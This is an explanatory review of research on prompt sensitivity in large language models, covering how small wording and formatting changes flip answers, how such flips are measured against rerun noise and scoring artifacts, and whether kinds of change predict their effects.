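# Unpredictability of which prompt changes alter a language model's answer

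## What has to be predicted, and why it matters

A large language model is a program that continues a given text. People use these models to answer questions, sort documents and write code by giving them a prompt, which is the whole text the model receives before it answers. The same question can be worded and laid out in many ways, and sometimes changing only the wording or layout changes the answer. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity.

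In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, at which city the Blue and White Niles meet. It correctly answered Khartoum. When "geographical location" replaced "city", it answered "Sudan's confluence", which does not match the expected answer. Such a change in the answer to one question is a flip. The edit was slight and meant to keep the question the same, though a strict reader could object that a confluence is a geographical location, so the new question permits the new answer.

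### From a prompt to an answer

Before a model can process a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model recomputes the list for each position, drawing on that position and the ones to its left; the list at a given layer is a hidden state. As Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe the last step, an output layer takes the hidden state at the final position and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

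$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the sampling temperature. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn, and at temperature zero the software takes the top one. Experimenters like temperature zero because the same prompt should then give the same answer, although *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) calls the result only "quasi-deterministic". Some current models do not offer this setting. Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), so its answer to an unchanged prompt may vary by chance.

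In a working system, the user's question is only part of the prompt. The developer writes a template, the fixed part into which each question is inserted. It usually contains instructions and a list of permitted answers, and it may contain few-shot examples, which are solved cases for the model to imitate. The template's format is its layout, meaning its separators, spacing, capitals and option labels. Errica and colleagues show a case in which GPT-3.5 had to sort questions by what they ask about, and adding a grammatical article to the description of one category changed the model's choice. A software library had assembled that prompt from the developer's code, so the developer might never have looked at the text that changed the answer.

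A perturbation is any change to the prompt that should not change the task or the correct answer. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 perturbations in 11 families, including typing errors, tabs in place of spaces, curly quotation marks and full rewordings that change the words or sentence structure. Some of the changed answers in Tran's collection come from edits that most readers would not notice. On a set of school science questions, changing "of" to "off" in a question about which item is not a form of precipitation changed the answer from wind to snow. A few doubled spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?" changed another answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

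Edits this small can matter because they alter the tokens or their positions, which changes the hidden states and therefore the scores. Whether the answer changes depends on the margin, the amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds the runner-up's. For multiple-choice questions, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, compute the margin as the gap between the score of the correct option letter and that of its nearest rival. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the exact condition for the answer to change, which is that another answer's score must gain on the top score by more than the original gap between them. That paper studies rounding errors in the hardware, but the same condition applies to a reworded prompt.

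Suppose option A scores 9.0 and option B scores 7.5, so the model answers A. A prompt change that adds 3 points to both scores leaves the answer the same. A change that takes 0.8 from A and adds 0.8 to B moves the scores much less, but it switches the answer to B. The gap between the scores can start to shrink before the answer changes. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed some accents from a French arithmetic question whose answer is 300. Qwen3-14B still chose the right answer but gave it a different probability, and after a further edit of the same kind it chose a wrong option.

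A long answer has no single margin, because each token has its own. If one token changes, the model predicts every later token from the changed text. Evaluators therefore usually extract the final answer, such as the number at the end of a calculation, and compare only that.

### Average movement, fragile questions, single flips

Prompt sensitivity is usually measured as the change in a model's accuracy when a perturbation is applied to a whole test. This change is often small. When Yu and colleagues added typing errors to French questions, or removed accents or apostrophes, six models lost between 0.63 and 1.79 percentage points at the heavier setting. But gains and losses cancel out in this average. When Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", around fifty answers changed on each model, although accuracy stayed nearly level.

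Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how gains and losses in right answers cancel when questions are reworded. They tested 13 models, none of them current frontier models, at temperature zero, using rewordings that had passed automatic checks of meaning. They graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the grade on the original wording with the most common grade across the rewordings. In their most striking case, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on a factual test by either grade, though the two grades differed on 23% of the questions. The paper's flip rates imply that the model lost right answers on about 6% of the questions and gained them on another 6%, so the losses and gains cancelled almost exactly. The other grade changes, about half of the total, were between a wrong answer and no answer.

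A different thing to ask is which questions are fragile. Errica and colleagues define a sensitivity for each question $x$ in a classification task with $C$ categories:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of category $c$, averaged over many rewordings of the template (they used 30). If the model picks the same category with certainty every time, $S$ is 0. If the rewordings split evenly between two categories out of six, it is about 0.39, and an even spread over all six gives 1. The average of $S$ over all questions is a measure of overall movement, so one formula serves both purposes. It cannot say which rewording to worry about, though. Shuffle the answers among the 30 rewordings and $S$ stays the same.

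Results from Faghih and colleagues for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, show how much that omission matters. The model solved 94.0% of the problems in their original wording, but it solved only 70.0% of them in every wording tried. The reported averages imply that it got about two in three wordings right on the remaining 30%, so someone with a perfect list of these fragile problems would still not know which wordings to avoid.

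So the hardest question concerns a single pair: will this perturbation flip this question?

### The prediction problem

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, write the event down exactly. Let $f$ be the model, $q$ a question with correct answer $a^*$, and $q'$ its perturbed version. Then

$$\text{flip}(q, q') = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad f(q) = a^* \ \text{ and } \ f(q') \neq a^*,$$

and 0 otherwise. Their perturbations were as mild as a new name for a character, or the word "dollars" in place of the dollar sign, and three small open models flipped on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems. The prediction problem follows directly: given a model, a question that it answers correctly and a perturbation, forecast whether the model will get the perturbed version wrong. Where answers vary by chance, $f(q)$ has to stand for the most common answer over repeated samples, which is how Zeng, Assis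 and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, label their cases.

The definition leaves out flips from wrong to right. These are fairly common, but a person who certifies a system wants to know which of its correct answers will stay correct when the prompt changes.

Predicting whether a prompt change will alter a model's answer also differs from the task Razavi and colleagues set, in which forecasters predict whether a model will answer a given wording correctly, regardless of how it answered the original. A forecaster can score well on their task by recognising hard questions, without knowing anything about the effect of a rewording.

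Accuracy can be a misleading score for forecasts of flips, because flips may be rare. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers change in 5% of cases. A forecaster who always predicts "no flip" is right 95% of the time but never identifies a flip. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of such a constant guess. Others report AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

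### What the forecaster may look at

The problem is easier or harder depending on the information allowed, and results obtained with different information are not comparable. There are four levels:

- The text alone. The forecaster has both versions of the prompt, and perhaps a record of the model's results on other questions from which to train a classifier.
- The model's own forecast. Zeng and colleagues show the model the original and the modified prompt and ask whether the change would alter its answer. A correct reply need not come from any insight into itself; general knowledge of how language models behave may be enough.
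- The model's internals on the original prompt, such as the margin and the hidden states. One run per question supplies them, however many perturbations follow.
- The model's internals on the perturbed prompt, which reveal how far the perturbation moved the hidden states and in what direction.

The model's internals on the original prompt are the same whichever perturbation comes next, so on their own they can only separate fragile questions from firm ones. Hu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.869 for the margin alone in Qwen3-32B, which is a strong result for identifying fragile questions. To predict which of two rewordings will change the answer, a forecaster also needs information about the rewordings themselves.

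With measurements on the perturbed prompt, Hu and colleagues reach 0.953, but anyone who has run the model on that prompt could simply read the answer. The measurements come from layers 52 to 54 of a 64-layer model, and the answer was a single letter, so most of the computation needed to produce it was already done. Liu and Chu's upper limit on how much a perturbation can change a token's log probability has the same problem, because one of its two factors is the distance between the hidden states of the two prompts, which requires processing both. Work of this kind may explain flips, but as a forecast it could save compute only where generating the answer takes far more compute than reading the prompt, for instance when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first.

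Access also matters, because anyone with the model's weights can read its hidden states, but a customer who rents the model over the internet usually gets the answer and, at best, a few of the scores.

### Why a forecast would be worth having

A developer tests a system on a few wordings, but users write others, and the two differ systematically. Test questions tend to be in standard written language, while French users, as Yu and colleagues note, may leave out accents and apostrophes. Faghih and colleagues add that phrasing varies with language proficiency, cultural background and dialect, so the same people may repeatedly use wordings that the model answers badly.

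Developers cannot test every variant of a prompt. Tran's catalogue contains about sixty ordinary edits that keep the meaning. Applying two of them in sequence, where the order can matter, already gives more than three thousand variants of every question, even without varying which words get typing errors. With a reliable forecast, the developer could focus testing on the variants most likely to fail, and the running system could send a risky wording for a second check.

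Without a way to predict which rewordings change the answer, a pass on the tested wordings is weak evidence about any other particular wording. Of the GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 solved as originally worded, it got 25.9% right under some rewordings and wrong under others. A tester who saw only the original wording would have recorded a pass for all of these. Testers can still sample wordings to estimate a failure rate, but they can't tell from that rate which users will encounter the failures.

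Faghih and colleagues found that, across models, accuracy on the original wording closely tracks average accuracy over rewordings, so a buyer who wants the generally better model can mostly rely on an ordinary test. That test is not enough when each case matters separately, as in medicine, where getting one patient's answer right does not make up for getting another's wrong. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) examines prompt sensitivity in medicine and recounts earlier experiments in which added whitespace or a polite expression changed models' predictions.

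The difficulty grows when a system feeds the output of one model call into the next. Errica and colleagues point out that the number of potential failure paths then grows exponentially with the number of steps, and recommend that engineers examine each step individually.

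## Establishing that a perturbation really changed the answer

Forecasting which prompt changes will flip an answer requires a reliable record of past flips, but an apparent flip can be misleading for three reasons. The reworded prompt may ask for something slightly different. The model's answers may vary between runs, so repeating the original prompt could also have changed the answer. Or the model may give the same answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise.

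### Does the new wording ask the same thing?

Experimenters need many rewordings, so they usually have a language model write them. Errica and colleagues, for example, told models to rephrase a task description by changing its length or adding unnecessary words, without changing its meaning. The model may change the meaning anyway, so someone has to screen the results.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe in unusual detail how they screen reworded prompts for LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. They reword only the judge's instructions, not the text to be graded. In one pair, the first version asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate", and both ask for YES or NO. A program checks that the two versions allow the same answers, that YES means the same in both, that the vocabulary fits the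 task and that the versions are not near-copies.

The check on the meaning of YES corrects a mistake in an earlier version of the benchmark. One template asked whether a response contained factual errors, so NO meant that the response was accurate, and a judge that answered both versions of the prompt correctly seemed to have changed its answer. The apparent flip rate was almost the same for every judge, which suggested a fault in the test because real sensitivity should differ between models.

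Rules like these cannot establish that "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard for a given judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tried a model-based check, which approved every pair, but they disregarded it because the checking models had consulted the generator of the pairs instead of judging the pairs as shown. No independent reader scored the pairs either. The benchmark has only forty pairs of instructions, though, so a sceptic can read them all. Experiments that reword every question separately, as Faghih and colleagues did, cannot be checked by reading so small a set.

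Sometimes a model's answer changes with the wording because the original prompt is unclear. In the TREC dataset, questions are classified by the type of answer they call for. Errica and colleagues ranked TREC questions by how sensitive Llama 3 was to rewordings of the prompt. The ten most sensitive questions all concerned dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?", and the prompt did not make clear that dates belong in the category Number. Across 30 rewordings, the model chose Number about half the time. After the researchers added a sentence placing dates under Number, it did so 86% of the time. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from this gap in the instructions, which led the model to classify dates differently under different rewordings.

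To find groups of questions with a common problem, Errica and colleagues use a second measure, consistency. For two questions $x$ and $x'$ that belong in the same category, it is

$$C(x,x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|\,p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x')\,\right|$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is again the probability of category $c$ averaged over the rewordings. If the answers to both questions split evenly between Number and Description, consistency is 1. The rewordings cause the same trouble in both, so one change to the prompt may cure both. If the model always files one question under Number and the other under Description, consistency is 0 although neither question is sensitive to wording at all. More work on rewordings is then unlikely to help.

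### Would a rerun have changed the answer too?

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a tester runs each wording 20 times. A appears in 13 runs of the original and 8 runs of the rewording, so the majority answer flips. The share of A fell by 0.25, but the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20} + \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{20}} \approx 0.15$$

A 95% interval for the difference in the probability of A therefore runs from about −0.05 to 0.55, which includes no change. If the model gave A with probability 0.525 under both wordings, two sets of 20 runs would produce opposite majorities about one time in three. The tester needs roughly 60 runs of each wording for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.25.

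On a whole test set, a paired analysis compares each question's results under the two prompts, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison. The classic version, McNemar's test, counts the questions that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right, then checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. Gains and losses cancel, so with 12 of each the test detects no difference, although 24 results changed. To learn whether 24 is more than rerun noise, the tester has to repeat the unchanged prompt and count the changes there as well.

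Bellibatlu and colleagues build this into their design by sending each item to the judge four times, twice under each wording. Their measure is

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

where $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under both wordings, and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share on which it repeats its verdict when the prompt is identical. A negative value means that rewording costs agreement beyond rerun noise. To get a margin of error they resample whole items 2,000 times, which keeps the verdicts on each item together.

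The sensitivity measure of Errica and colleagues needs a similar correction when answers vary between runs. It rests on the entropy $H$ of the averaged probabilities, written $\bar p$ here. With $Q$ rewordings and $p_i$ for the probabilities under rewording $i$, that entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The sensitivity score used by Errica and colleagues adds two parts. The first is how much the answer varies when the same wording is rerun. The second, an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, measures how much the answers differ between wordings. A model that chooses at random between two categories under every wording therefore gets the same score as one that always gives one category under half the wordings and the other category under the rest. Errica and colleagues set the temperature to zero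 and fixed the random seed, which should keep the first part small.

Longer replies need another method, because two of them rarely match word for word. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, test whether the whole range of replies has shifted:

1. Sample $k$ replies to the original prompt and $k$ to the perturbed one.
2. Turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity of pairs of replies. $P_0$ collects the similarities among replies to the original. $P_1$ collects those between a reply to the original and a reply to the perturbed prompt.
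3. Measure the distance $\omega(P_0, P_1)$ between the two collections. It is 0 if they are identical.
4. Pool the replies, shuffle them into two new groups many times and recompute $\omega$. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $\omega$ is at least as large as it was for the real groups.

When Rauba and colleagues applied this test to paraphrased questions, 5% of the paraphrases significantly changed the replies of GPT-3.5, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 33% for Gemma 2 9B. Their significance threshold was 0.05, so even a model with no sensitivity to paraphrasing would show about 5%. The test detects any shift in the replies that the embedding captures, which may include tone or detail, so a significant result does not necessarily mean that the answer changed.

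Testers often set the temperature to zero in the hope of avoiding so many runs. That removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers. The model's token scores then differ in their last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this is enough to change a token when the top two scores are nearly equal.

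Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differences between runs of the same prompt mainly to varying server load, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). A popular account instead attributed the differences to the parallel units of a graphics processor (GPU) finishing their work in a random order, but the lab points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the user has no control over which batch a request joins. In the lab's experiment, as recounted in slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs at temperature zero gave 80 distinct outputs, and all 1,000 agreed once the software calculated in the same way for every batch size.

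Changing the batch does not always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the small model Qwen3-8B in five batch settings, and only one output differed from the one produced when the prompt ran alone. The difference began at token 58.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of four open models at temperature zero on 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. On a larger mathematics test, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. In one case, two runs diverged at a word where one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have"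 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Calculating in 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation, but someone who rents a model usually cannot choose the number format. For those with enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, with several runs and error bars.

Reruns of the same prompt can also agree while two versions of the prompt give different answers. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked for the 20 most promising. Each model's list hardly changed over ten runs of the same prompt. Across two versions of the prompt, Claude's lists shared all 20 genes and GPT-5.2's shared 17, but Gemini's shared only 3.

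The difference in instructions can explain why Gemini's list changed, whereas rerun noise cannot. Riasat calls the two versions semantically equivalent, but one asks the model to weigh effect size and statistical evidence together, while the other tells it to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. A model that follows instructions should change its list. We can't tell how much of Gemini's change was a mistake without a correct list for each version. Claude's stability doesn't show that it did well either, because none of its genes matched the reference list on an almost identical prompt.

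### Did the answer change, or only its score?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each, at temperature zero. GPT-4o wrote the templates, which vary the instructions, option labels and requested reply format.

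They then compared two ways of scoring, conventional answer matching and an LLM judge. The matching method varies by test. On multiple-choice tests, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and doesn't read a written answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counts shared words, so "Fifty years" earns half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH, it extracts the final expression and checks whether it is algebraically equal to the right one. The LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the two answers matched.

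On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 under answer matching ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and computed the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order:

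| Benchmark | Answer matching | LLM judge, same models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

SimpleQA, a factual test, has no standard matching program, and its correlation under the judge was 0.81. The result for MATH suggests that careful matching can do as well as a judge. Two older models, Llama 2 and the first Mistral 7B, also varied much less under the judge, so the steadiness of newer models does not fully explain the improvement.

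However, in the multiple-choice comparison, answer matching scored option probabilities while the judge scored written replies, so part of the improvement may come from letting the model write an answer rather than from the change of grader. NarrativeQA gives a cleaner comparison of the graders because both methods score written text.

To check the judge, three students graded 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less closely on NarrativeQA (0.67). For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect across the twelve templates. The share was 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

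Hua and colleagues interpret the 73% as evidence of stability. The other 27% matters more to someone who must certify individual answers, because on those questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even when humans did the grading. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions changed in this way, yet the judge found almost no change in Gemma 2's accuracy, so gains and losses must have nearly cancelled.

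The 27% may include some false flips. Hua and colleagues did not rerun their prompts, so they could not subtract rerun noise. On MATH, they changed the solved examples in the prompt as well as the wording. One multiple-choice template also asks which answer the model "prefers". The 27% may also miss some flips, because a question that the model always gets wrong counts as stable even if its wrong answer keeps changing.

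### Judges are sensitive to wording too

If an LLM judge replaces answer matching, the measurement also depends on how reliable the judge is. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items across four tasks. The judges decided whether a statement was true, rated a summary's coherence from one to five, picked the more relevant of two passages, and picked the better of two responses.

After accounting for rerun noise, rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factuality, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. Llama 3 8B, for example, repeated its coherence ratings for all 250 summaries when rerun with an identical instruction, but changed a third of them when the instruction was reworded.

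Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for small shifts. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. The 25 judges come from only eight vendors, and models from the same vendor share training data and methods. After the researchers corrected for this, the loss clearly exceeded two points only on coherence and factuality. They chose two points as the smallest loss of practical interest after seeing the first judge's results.

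Subtracting rerun noise can make an inconsistent judge look insensitive to wording. In the worked example, A is chosen 65% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. Two runs agree about 53% of the time when the wording is the same and 47% when it differs, a loss of only 6 points even though the majority answer flipped. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured loss of agreement from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. They exclude from their pooled results any case in which a judge repeats its own verdict less than 90% of the time.

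In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models chose the better of two good answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the majority. At temperature zero, disagreement fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first, since the order was random. Yagubyan also tried a second template on ten of the tasks, with 20 runs per template, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because majorities of 20 runs can easily differ by chance and the second template also added step-by-step instructions.

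These results do not overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues. Their judge compared each reply with a reference answer, which is easier than rating coherence, and it used the same instructions for every template. Poorly chosen instructions could raise or lower all the scores, but they would not by themselves create or hide differences between templates. The choice of judge can matter, though. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.020, compared with 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

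*JudgeSense* comes closest to applying all three checks, with rules for equivalent wording, repeated prompts and a fixed set of permitted verdicts. It estimates that a single rewording lowers a judge's agreement by about 3 to 6 points on two-way choices and 18 on a five-point scale. For ordinary questions, the human-graded 27% from Hua and colleagues has passed only the check on scoring. It is also the share of questions whose answers changed at least once over twelve templates, so any one rewording should have a smaller effect. Rerunning each template on the same 300 questions would show how much of the 27% is noise.

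## Whether the kind of change tells you its effect

The simplest way to predict which prompt changes will alter a model's answer would be to list which kinds of change are risky and which are safe. Misspellings might always be risky, for example, and extra line breaks always safe. Such a list would work only if each kind of change had roughly the same effect across prompts, tasks and models.

### Formats that differ only in layout

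The founding study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), tested mild edits that change only a prompt's format. It defines a grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt. The basic unit is a field, which has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A space, a line break or a mark such as a double bar joins one field to the next. In multiple-choice questions, the options also have a numbering style and a wrapper, so (A) can become [A] or (I). Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields with the same names and differ only in these choices and in capitalization. The words stay the same, so it is hard to argue that the new prompt has a different meaning.

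Sclar and colleagues applied the grammar to 53 tasks (19 multiple-choice and 34 classification), keeping the instructions and solved examples fixed. They tested Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon 7B, and GPT-3.5, all long superseded. With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported for Llama 2 13B was 76. They then used a search algorithm to look for the best and worst of 320 formats. The median spread was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, with maximums of 87.6 and 56.2. These spreads depend on how many formats were tried, since trying more can only widen them.

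Sclar and colleagues usually scored answers by the probabilities the model gave each option, and the spreads in accuracy were even larger when they matched the start of the written reply instead. Both methods are forms of answer matching, which Hua and colleagues found can exaggerate sensitivity, so the size of the spreads is uncertain. For forecasting, their size matters less than whether the accuracies follow a pattern.

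### Single features and single edits

Sclar and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on 31 tasks with 500 random formats each. For each feature, they grouped the formats by choice, for example all formats with a colon and all with a dash, and compared the groups' accuracies. Two choices differ weakly if the middle halves of their accuracies do not overlap, and strongly if the full ranges, excluding outliers, do not overlap. The last two columns give the share of tasks in which at least two choices differed.

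| Feature | Median spread (points) | Weak difference | Strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator between field name and text | 13.2 | 43% | 22% |
| Numbering style of options (letters, Roman numerals) | 17.3 | 45% | 10% |
| Joint between fields | 14.4 | 29% | 1% |
| Capitals in field names | 18.8 | 3% | 0% |
| Wrapper around option number | 17.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Gap between "Option" and its number | 23.8 | 0% | 0% |

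(One task in 31 is already 3%, so the 1% must be a slip or a count of something else.)

The separator and the numbering style help somewhat to predict accuracy. The other features help less or not at all. The gap before the option number has the largest median spread, but no task shows even a weak difference between its values. This can happen when the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the format. If [A] beats (A) after a colon but loses to it after a dash, the two wrappers can have similar average scores, and knowing only the wrapper does not help predict the score. The differences between separators hold only within one task, and finding them required testing 500 formats on that task.

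A single edit can still change accuracy a lot. When Llama 2 7B had to sort passages into four types of stereotype, it got 4.3% right with colons after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the colons must have made the model favour particular wrong labels. Capitals had opposite effects in two other tasks. Changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4% in one, while changing "Passage" and "Answer" to upper case raised it from 37.2% to 44.1% in the other.

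These examples were selected, and most edits make little difference to accuracy. Among single edits sampled across all 53 tasks, 11% moved accuracy by five points or more when answers were scored by probabilities, and 24% did when answers were scored by the start of the reply. It is hard to know in advance which edits will have a large effect.

Testing nearby formats might help if accuracy changed smoothly from one to the next. Sclar and colleagues tested this on 300 chains of three formats in each of 24 tasks. Each format in a chain was one edit away from the one before. A chain is monotonic if accuracy rises at both steps or falls at both. Three unrelated numbers can come in six orders, two of them monotonic, so 33.3% of chains would be monotonic by chance. The measured shares were 32.4% for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. If each edit had the same effect whatever the rest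 of the format, two edits to different features would move accuracy in the same direction about half the time, and the share would be nearer 50%.

So in about two thirds of the chains, the middle format did not score between the formats on either side of it. An engineer who has tested two formats can't assume that one between them will perform similarly, or expect the next edit to help because the last one did.

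Some of this disorder may be sampling error. Each accuracy came from 250 questions, and where two formats differ by a point or two, another 250 might reverse their order. The test also measures only the order of the scores, not the distance between them. Most single edits change accuracy by less than five points, so a tested format's accuracy is still roughly that of its neighbours, though it does not help predict the rare edit that lowers accuracy by 78 points.

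*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) found a similar lack of pattern when sentences were added to the prompt or it was reworded. Across 11 tasks, promising the model a one-dollar tip raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 41.8% to 52.0%, but lowered that of Llama 2 70B from 65.0% to 62.1% and left GPT-3.5 almost unchanged. Turning the question into a command typically changed more answers than other small edits, such as greetings and added spaces. It raised accuracy by 7.6 points in the 7B model and lowered it by 3.3 points in the 13B model. The kind of edit gave some idea of how many answers would change, but not of whether accuracy would rise or fall.

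### Typing errors, padding and rewordings

Later work covers more kinds of change and newer models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, perturbed the questions of eight standard tests and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. They sorted their perturbations into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typing errors, split or merged words, dropped small words and extra spaces.
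- Padding puts spaces, line breaks or quotation marks before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst perturbation in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests. Because only the worst perturbation counts, a group with more perturbations has more chances to include one that causes a large loss.

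| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

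Word-level changes, such as misspellings, lowered every model's score more than paraphrasing did, even though paraphrasing changes a sentence more deeply. The drop from word-level changes was similar across models, between 6.5 and 9.4 points. This pattern is the best candidate for a general rule. However, Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase written by a language model may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language. If so, human rewordings could be harder than the model-written ones.

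The effect of padding, by contrast, varies widely between models. It lowers GPT-5's score by less than one point and Llama 3.1 8B's by more than 21, and its effects on two sizes of Qwen3 differ by a factor of three. Paraphrasing is usually mild, but GPT-5 is an exception. A tester who had learned from the open models that padding is dangerous and paraphrasing is safe would be wrong on both counts about GPT-5.

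The contrast persists as the number of changes increases. Romanou and colleagues added more and more typing errors to each prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and accuracy fell fairly steadily. Adding more spaces and line breaks left accuracy level or made it fluctuate mildly, while adding more quotation marks eventually caused sharp drops. *LANTERN* (2026) likewise reports that more typing errors steadily lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the small model Gemma 2 2B stayed near its baseline even at a perturbation rate of 50%, but it got few questions right to begin with and so had little accuracy to lose.

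Perturbations also interact. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU with pairs of perturbations applied in sequence. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either perturbation alone, and the result depended on which was applied first. Measuring the effects of misspelling and padding separately would therefore not show how a model responds to a prompt with both.

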